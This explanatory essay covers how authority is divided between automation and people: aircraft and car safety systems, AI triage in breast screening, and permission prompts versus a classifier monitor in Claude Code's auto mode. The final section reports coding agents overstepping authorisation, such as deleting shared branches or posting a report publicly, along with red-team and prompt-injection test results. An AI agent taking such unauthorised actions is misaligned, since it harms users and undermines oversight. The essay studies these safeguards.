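Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn or lose track of their height while looking for a target. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Its engineers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not impede the pilot, and their third that it prevent collisions. Not impeding the pilot came before preventing collisions because pilots often fly low on purpose. If the system kept pulling them up when they were safe, they would turn it off and lose its protection.

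The computer constantly predicts the path the jet would take if it began an escape manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It acts only when the path would barely clear the ground. It then rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The reasoning is the same as for the car that waits until 14 metres, but the jet's computer must also account for the shape of the ground and the angle of the dive.

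In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and the jet dived faster than the speed of sound. The instructor shouted over the radio to recover, but the student was unconscious and couldn't act on the warning. The jet's automated system pulled it out of the dive, and the student survived. By 2019 the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least seven pilots.

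### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the plane would handle like older 737s when its nose was unusually high. The system pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Like the F-16's system, it acted to keep the plane safe without the pilots asking, but it wasn't designed as a last-second rescue.

MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain used the trim switches to bring it back up, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

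Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise an MCAS malfunction within seconds and cut the power to the stabiliser. A different Lion Air crew had done this in the same plane the day before the first crash, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. But the faulty sensor also set off several warnings, and Boeing hadn't tested how crews would cope with all of them at once.

| Condition | F-16 system | Original MCAS |
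|---|---|---|
| Good evidence of danger | Compares the flight path with a terrain map and checks its data | Relied on one sensor |
| Waits while the pilot can still act | Acts at the last moment | Acted whenever the sensor reading was too high |
| Acts briefly, then stops | One manoeuvre | Could start again after each correction |
| Easy to override | The pilot can override it from the controls | Pulling back on the control column didn't stop it |
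| The crew knows about it | Pilots train with it | Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual |

Boeing's redesign fixed most of these faults. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back. The computer can't tell which of the two sensors is wrong, but staying off is safe as long as the crew can fly the plane without its help. A car with both a camera and a radar can use the same kind of check, but it will then miss some dangers that only one of them detects.

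### When there is no time to decide

Drivers formally have final authority because they can cancel the braking, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react has little chance to do so 0.9 seconds before a collision. The engineers who set the braking threshold effectively made the decision for every driver long beforehand.

Letting a machine override a person is easier to accept in a car than it was on the 737 MAX. Emergency braking takes over briefly, when the driver has hardly any time to decide, whereas the Lion Air crew had more than ten minutes in the air and kept making the right correction. An aircraft crew with that much time should be able to overrule the system and keep it from re-engaging. Similarly, when a classifier blocks a coding agent's command, the command can usually wait until a person has looked at it.

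FMVSS 127 mostly prevents drivers from choosing beforehand whether to use the system. It bans a button whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off, except in police vehicles. Carmakers asked for such a button, and NHTSA refused. Other controls, such as a towing mode in a car that can't brake safely with a trailer, may still turn the system off as a side effect.

The ban makes sense where the system works well, because many of the people the system protects are pedestrians or passengers in other cars, who have no say in whether the driver leaves it on. The ban is harder to justify for a driver whose car keeps braking for shadows. The rule requires a warning light for malfunctions, but software that mistakes a shadow for a car may not detect a malfunction. Without an off switch, that driver has to put up with the phantom braking or stop using the car until the manufacturer fixes it.

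## Sharing the reading of mammograms

A decision about a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) can wait a few days, so screening programmes can choose who looks at a scan first, who looks second and whether anyone looks at all. Researchers in Germany, Sweden, Spain and Britain have each divided this work differently, so breast screening allows an unusually direct comparison of arrangements.

### Two readers for every scan

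Screening programmes invite women without symptoms, and very few of them have cancer. In many European programmes two specialists read each scan, because either may miss a small tumour. In Germany, if either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If they are still worried, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound and perhaps a biopsy.

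*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 German women through this process. Out of every 1,000 scans, about 118 went to a consensus conference. About 42 women came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have cancer.

Double reading takes a lot of specialists' time, and specialists are scarce. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK, forecast to reach 40% by 2028. A model might find cancers that both readers miss, or it might take over some of the reading. The four designs balance these aims differently.

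| Study | Scans the model rates as low risk | Scans the model rates as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Two readers, who may see a "normal" tag | Two readers, with an alert if one calls the scan normal |
| MASAI, Sweden | One reader | Two readers |
| AITIC, Spain | No reader | Two readers, with the model's support |
| Google's study, Britain | One reader and the model | One reader and the model, then two people if the case needs arbitration |

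### A model that waits for the radiologist

PRAIM tested software from the German company Vara at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 57% of scans as "normal" because they looked very unlikely to show cancer. It also has a safety net for the few scans it rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads these without help, and if they call one normal, an alert marks the suspicious area and asks for a second look. The radiologist can reject the alert. The software shows nothing for scans that fall between the two groups.

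Radiologists used the software for 260,739 of the women, whom the study calls the AI group.

| Safety net in the AI group | Scans |
|---|---|
| Model rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Only about 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. By the alert formula from the Nairobi clinics, that can still be a bargain, because a second look is cheap and a missed cancer is not. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans in the safety net and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. If each alert cost the extra 69 seconds, all 2,233 took about 43 hours, or 13 minutes for each cancer found. (This leaves out the consensus conferences.)

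Eisemann and colleagues say that the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be a slight overestimate, since the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same scans. Some of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected may have been correct, and the researchers plan to check this after two to three years of follow-up.

Overall, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

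These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used Vara's viewer to read all the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once. The comparison group therefore received more of the difficult scans and more of the cancers.

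The researchers corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated the probability e that a particular set of radiologists would use the software on a scan, given whether the scan had a tag. They then gave each scan read with the software a weight of 1 − e and each scan read without it a weight of e. Suppose two radiologists use the software for 80% of 1,000 tagged scans and 40% of 1,000 untagged ones. After weighting, the tagged scans count as 160 read with the software and 160 read without it, and the untagged scans count as 240 read with it and 240 without, so tagged scans make up 40% of both groups.

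| | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged scans | 800 × 0.2 = 160 | 200 × 0.8 = 160 |
| Untagged scans | 400 × 0.6 = 240 | 600 × 0.4 = 240 |

After weighting, the two groups contain the same mix of easy and difficult scans. Scans that these radiologists would almost always read in the same way get little weight, because they offer little to compare.

Before weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the weighting. The researchers chose the method after it removed the bias in a simulation, and a placebo analysis, with no real intervention, gave a difference of only 0.8%. But weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for switching software. If radiologists also switched because a scan looked worrying, the comparison group would still have too many cancers, and the true benefit would be larger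 than 17.6%. Other unrecorded habits could have biased the result the other way, and a randomised trial would avoid both problems.

### One reader or two

In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with a model called Transpara, which gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial combined a form of referral with decision support.

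*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main results in January 2026. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a scan that seemed normal. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews these results together with the trial's earlier ones, including a 44.2% fall in reading workload.

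| | With the model | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new method "noninferior", or not meaningfully worse, if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore gives good evidence that halving the number of readers for most scans did little harm, but it doesn't show that the model reduced interval cancers.

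The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, though it needs some care. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

With the model, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, only because radiologists found more cancers. So most of the improvement comes from finding the extra cancers, and its value depends on whether those cancers would ever have caused harm.

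MASAI also can't show which part of the design produced its results. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers while the scores saved them time, or radiologists reading alone may have taken more care because they had no colleague to rely on.

### No reader at all

Radiologists still looked at every scan in MASAI. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results of AITIC, a trial in Córdoba that automated some of the decisions. If Transpara rated a scan as low risk, the new method recorded it as normal, and nobody read it. Two radiologists read the remaining scans with the model's support.

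The trial included 31,301 women and applied both methods to every scan, so each woman also had ordinary double reading. This made the comparison precise and protected the women if the model wrongly cleared a scan. The new method cut the reading work by 63.6% and raised the detection rate by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

It also led to 14.8% more recalls. The researchers had hoped to show that recalls wouldn't rise by more than a set margin, but they couldn't. (A news report by Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly says the opposite, but it gives the actual rates, 4.8% and 5.5%.) Per 1,000 women, that is about seven extra recalls for one extra cancer found. Ordinary double reading in the trial led to nearly eight recalls for each cancer found, so the extra recalls weren't unusually wasteful.

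The local rules may explain part of the rise. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, the Córdoba programme has no consensus conference, and either reader can recall a woman. If the model makes each reader slightly more suspicious, no later step removes the weaker suspicions. In PRAIM, by contrast, the consensus conference dismissed half of the alerts that radiologists had accepted.

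With ordinary mammograms, the new method found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same, and the reading work still fell by 65.5%.

### Replacing the second reader

Britain's National Health Service requires two people to read each mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Google model could replace the second reader. The researchers ran the model on old scans from 115,973 women and checked which women developed cancer within 39 months. The model caught 54.1% of these cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to three years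 after the scan. The model also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

In a simulation, replacing the second reader with an AI model cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. The simulation did not include arbitration, in which other readers make the final decision. British centres send a scan to arbitration when its two readers disagree, and some centres arbitrate every recall.

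Warren and colleagues added arbitration, with 22 readers working in pairs on 8,732 cases from two London centres, and most of the model's advantage disappeared. Before arbitration, either the model or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. Pairing the model with the first reader still saved an estimated 36% to 44% of reading time and was no worse overall, but it didn't find cancers earlier.

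The arbitrating readers overruled the model on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. These decisions were often reasonable, even though they look like underreliance. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the model had marked the wrong place. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with harmless areas. Unlike the readers, the model didn't compare a scan with the woman's earlier ones, so it could flag a spot that hadn't changed in years. The readers also overruled 74% of its false alarms.

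Arbitration therefore removed the early warnings along with the false alarms. Lowering the model's threshold would help little, because readers who reject warnings they can't verify would probably reject the additional ones too. Warren and colleagues suggest that the model use earlier scans and show its confidence in each mark. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing software in place of the second reader.

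### Why thresholds need resetting on site

Kelly and colleagues also ran the model at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its recall threshold using old scans. In the first two weeks, the model would have recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the threshold, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Their target was at most two percentage points above the first readers' rates, so the model's rate at the second service was still well above it.

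The model could still distinguish scans with cancer from those without as well as it had before the move. The chance that a scan with cancer got a higher score than one without, a standard measure of ranking, was 0.98 both before and after. But the scores as a whole had shifted, so the old cut-off now flagged too many healthy women. One likely cause was new equipment. In the older data, the model recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer X-ray machine and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

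Software updates can have the same effect. In Norwegian data, an older version of Transpara gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%, according to *Performance across different versions*. That is an improvement, but in a programme like MASAI's, where the top score decides which women get a second reader, updating the model while keeping the old rule unintentionally changes staffing.

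### When a scan is worth reading

All these designs use some form of referral. The method behind PRAIM comes from *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). In that study, the model alone caught 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. But when the model decided only the scans it was confident about and referred the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher.

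In theory, this is complementarity, because a model that is worse on average can still be better on the scans that are easy for it. But the researchers assumed that radiologists would accept every confident judgement, and in PRAIM radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts.

A programme that wants to save work has to decide which scans nobody needs to read. Let p be the chance that a reader would find a cancer in the scan, M the cost of missing that cancer, and R the cost of reading the scan. The programme should leave the scan to the model when

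p × M < R.

Only cancers that a reader would find count towards p, because leaving a scan unread does not reduce detection if people could not see the tumour either.

PRAIM gives an estimate of p, because radiologists still read the tagged scans. In the AI group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged "normal", or one in about 7,700. Automating these scans is therefore worthwhile only if M, the cost of a missed cancer, is less than the cost of reading 7,700 scans. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged scan, so double reading that many would take about 168 hours of their time, or four working weeks. If double reading costs €10 per scan, M must be below about €77,000.

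Reading also has a cost that R leaves out. Those 154,891 scans led to 1,905 recalls, of which all but 20 were false alarms. If F is the cost of a false alarm, including the woman's anxiety, automation pays when

M < 7,700 × R + 94 × F.

With F at €200, the limit rises to about €96,000. The real value of M is hard to estimate, because a missed cancer doesn't necessarily lead to death. It may still be found when the woman notices a lump or comes back for her next screening, so M depends on how much the delay harms her.

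A shortage of radiologists makes R larger than their pay, because their time has other uses. Guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies. In the four weeks it takes to find one cancer among tagged scans, radiologists could instead read several thousand more women's scans, which would probably contain a few dozen cancers.

A group of scans can have a low average risk and still include many that are worth reading. Suppose 150,000 tagged scans contain 20 cancers, and missing one is as bad as having to read 5,000 more scans. The average risk is one in 7,500, below the threshold of one in 5,000, which suggests leaving them all unread. Suppose also that the 100,000 scans with the lowest scores contain only five of the cancers and the other 50,000 contain fifteen. Leaving the second group unread would save 50,000 readings, but the missed cancers would be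 as bad as 75,000 extra readings. The programme should automate the first group and keep reading the second, so it needs to estimate p close to the threshold as well as for the whole group.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading. This is encouraging, but almost all of the gain in detection comes from the safety net and the readers' work on the remaining scans. A programme that used only the automatic clearance would miss a few cancers that readers would have found, and it would find no additional ones.

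Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands had a model estimate both the risk that a scan shows cancer and its own certainty about that risk, and let it decide alone only when it was certain. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that, in a test on 41,469 old scans, the model could decide 38% alone with almost no change in cancer detection or recalls. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score, so their scans would go to human readers more often.

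### Learning to defer

A rule based only on the model's score does not account for how good radiologists are at reading a particular kind of scan. The general method for including this is learning to defer, in which the system learns from past cases both how to classify a case and when to hand it to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the method.

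Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from a simple objective. For each case the system keeps, count an error if the model gets it wrong. For each case it hands over, count an error if the expert gets it wrong, and add a charge for the expert's time if that matters. Training should make the total as small as possible:

total = model's errors on kept cases + expert's errors on deferred cases + charges for deferring.

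When there is no charge for deferring to the expert, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. If the model has a 90% chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has a 95% chance, the radiologist should read it. If the charge is 8% of the penalty for an error, it outweighs the radiologist's five-point advantage, and the model should decide. The cost rule for mammograms follows from the same objective, where p × M is the harm that a reader prevents and R is the charge.

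This total is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a case moves from one side to the other. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth function that treats "ask the expert" as a third possible answer, alongside "cancer" and "normal". They prove that minimising this function gives the same best rule as minimising the total, provided the model is flexible enough.

Training the model and its deferral rule together lets the model specialise. Suppose radiologists rarely miss lumps but often overlook tiny calcium deposits. A small model trained to find both would split its capacity between them. If it learns when to defer at the same time, it can leave the lumps to the radiologists and use its capacity for the deposits. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes this from a two-stage method, which keeps an existing model fixed and learns only when to defer. The two-stage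 method is more practical for a hospital that buys a certified product and can't retrain it.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an existing model and when to leave the case to clinicians. On British screening data, it cut false alarms by 25% compared with double reading and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%.

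The method needs records of how experts judged cases like the new ones, which many hospitals don't have for every scan. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent work on missing records and on dividing cases among experts. Training also relies on experts performing as they did before, which is doubtful once the easy cases are gone. In PRAIM's AI group, the untagged scans contained about 16 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6 in the whole group. A radiologist who sees only those scans may become more alert, more tired or quicker to recall patients.

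### Does a "normal" tag make readers careless?

In PRAIM, the safety-net alert appears after the radiologist's verdict, which avoids anchoring for the reasons given in the pilot studies, but the "normal" tag appears before the verdict. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, about half as long as on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. Vara's software also offers a list of tagged scans to read one after another.

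Faster reading could be sensible, since these scans are easier to read. A better test is to compare tagged scans in the AI group with those in the comparison group, where the software computed the same tag but the radiologists' viewer didn't display it.

| Scans the model classed as normal | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
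| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Showed cancer | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists who saw the tag found little more than half as many cancers per scan as the comparison group, but the tag may not have made them careless. They sent just as many scans to the conference, and careless readers would have sent fewer. The difference could also be chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total, and the radiologists' free choice of software affects these raw numbers. Some in the comparison group had probably noticed the tags in the list anyway.

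If readers without the tag find one cancer in about 4,300 scans, the cost rule favours automation only if a miss costs less than 4,300 readings, not 7,700. In that case, using the lower rate of one in 7,700 would treat a drop in detection caused by the tag as a reason to stop human reading. A programme could test whether the tag lowers detection by hiding it on a random share of scans.

Other evidence makes the worry credible. Sánchez reviews a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the model's suggestions were wrong. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that readers' trust in the model could also help, since readers who trust a correct "normal" tag will recall fewer healthy women. This benefit outweighs the harm only if the tag is almost always right.

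One proposed remedy for automation bias is to show readers how reliable the model is on each scan. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on such a system, which had a sensitivity of 93% and was correct in 94.6% of its negative results. In ordinary screening, a tool that called every scan normal would be correct more than 99% of the time, so the test scans presumably included far more cancers than usual, and the system needs testing in a real screening programme.

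### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Only some cases of DCIS become invasive.

In PRAIM, DCIS detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. So more than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, the type most likely to be harmless. MASAI's results look better on this point, because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel notes that most of MASAI's extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached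 the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit.

That is plausible, but small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. A stronger test is whether women in the model's group have fewer cancers in the following years, as they should if the model finds cancers early that would have surfaced anyway. In MASAI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with the model, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening round should therefore find fewer cancers in the model's group, with the drop accounting for most of the remaining 1.2 per 1,000. If it doesn't, many of those cancers were probably overdiagnosed. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

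Researchers can't answer this question by studying old scans, however many they use. In the NHS data, a woman counts as having cancer only if she was eventually diagnosed. If the model flags a harmless tumour that nobody ever diagnoses, the flag counts as a false alarm. In a live programme, the same flag could lead to a biopsy and an operation.

### Who answers for an unread scan?

A programme can ask two radiologists who missed a cancer what they saw. If no radiologist read the scan, the decision came from whoever chose the model and its threshold. Sánchez describes responsibility for such systems as spread across developers, the organisations that use them and individual clinicians. The AITIC researchers want more study of the legal and safety questions before programmes leave scans unread, and Eisemann and colleagues ask for guidelines on when a model may replace double reading.

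It seems right for the programme to bear that responsibility, because it sets the threshold and benefits from the saved work. A radiologist who never saw the scan can't reasonably be blamed, and only the programme has the records needed to see whether the model is missing cancers.

Automatic recalls and automatic all-clears also need different safeguards. If the model wrongly recalls a woman, she will see a doctor within weeks, and further tests will usually correct the error. If it wrongly clears her, she gets no second look until she has symptoms or returns for her next scan. In Verboom's simulation, the model alone would have made 19% of the recalls, and she suggests that radiologists might review those as well as the uncertain scans. But automatic all-clears save most of the work and are harder to check.

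A random audit of unread scans is a weak way to detect a faulty model. Suppose a programme leaves 154,891 scans unread, and radiologists later read 5% of them. At PRAIM's rate, those 7,745 scans would contain about one cancer that a reader could find. If a faulty update tripled the number of missed cancers, the audit would find about three, but it would also find three or more by chance about 8% of the time when nothing had changed. The programme could detect problems sooner by also tracking the share of scans that the model clears each week and testing every new version on old scans with known cancers before using it.

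Women may not accept scans that no radiologist has read, even if the checks are good. Verboom reports that most prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. MASAI's design meets that preference and still cuts reading by 44%, so a programme that follows AITIC instead has to justify leaving some scans unread to save another 20 percentage points.

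## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools on a computer. If a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. This reverses the usual roles, since the model does the work and a person can stop it if something goes wrong. The agent's actions affect real files and servers, so it can delete a database or publish a password as well as write bad code.

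A permission prompt shows the person a command, such as one to delete a folder, before the agent runs it, and the person accepts or refuses. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same as a tutor approving LearnLM's drafts.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a safe default, but it meant users could not start a large task and walk away. A single instruction can also lead to many requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that each instruction from a user set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, though not all of these needed approval.

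### From constant prompts to auto mode

People who see dozens of approval prompts a day stop reading them closely. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and it is the same problem as alert fatigue in clinics. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts.

Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment where it can't damage anything outside. This is safe, but users have to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Users could also turn the prompts off with a setting whose name includes the word "dangerously". By mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started without prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that approved some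 commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything.

Narrower rules are safer but can't express much of what developers want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in ordinary language. Built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of them by an automated count, and human checks suggested that the true share was lower. For example, a rule can block a particular command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what is in the file.

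Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a second model that checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. The classifier assesses how much damage an action could do and whether the user authorised it. The agent can read files and edit the project without this check, since the programmer can review and undo those edits.

The harder question is often whether the user authorised the action. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to put the report on a public website. The agent was trying to help both times. Auto mode is designed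 to block actions like the first, and it blocked the second.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

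Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most alarms are false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, a positive predictive value of 17%. If every block interrupted a person, this might cause alert fatigue again. But the agent handles most false alarms itself by trying another route, so the designers can set a more sensitive threshold than they could for a tool that interrupts a doctor.

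On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although the configuration for American health-privacy law still started with manual approval. Auto mode doesn't automatically approve some actions, such as recognised attempts to delete critical folders, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

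### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic based the change partly on an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

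The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0% of the commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, which would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Asking a person to approve everything the classifier allows would therefore require a lot of attention and add almost no safety, at least with people who review prompts as these testers did.

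The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain some of the decline.

The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer might read more carefully if a mistake could destroy a month of work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

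A bigger problem is that the published comparison covers only sensitivity. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been useless. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode rarely blocks commands it should allow, but that figure comes from a different test of an earlier version.

The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake can look like a sensible next step. The March test on 52 real actions is closer to that problem. Anthropic said then that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The August experiment shows that the classifier is better than a typical person clicking through prompts, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than a careful expert.

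Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

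### Outside tests and a rival agent

Anthropic brought in two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

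Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex offers a similar choice of permissions. Its Auto-review mode uses automated checks, while Full Access lets the agent act without them.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | With automated checks | Without them |
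|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the classifier had hardly anything left to catch, although Anthropic presents this as a success for auto mode. The Codex results are better evidence that automated review helps, since the attack success rate fell by more than two-thirds. The Codex results may be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which lacked protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs.

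Neither organisation compared auto mode with a person approving each action, so the main evidence for that comparison still comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. The company has a commercial interest in the result because it wants customers to leave agents running for longer.

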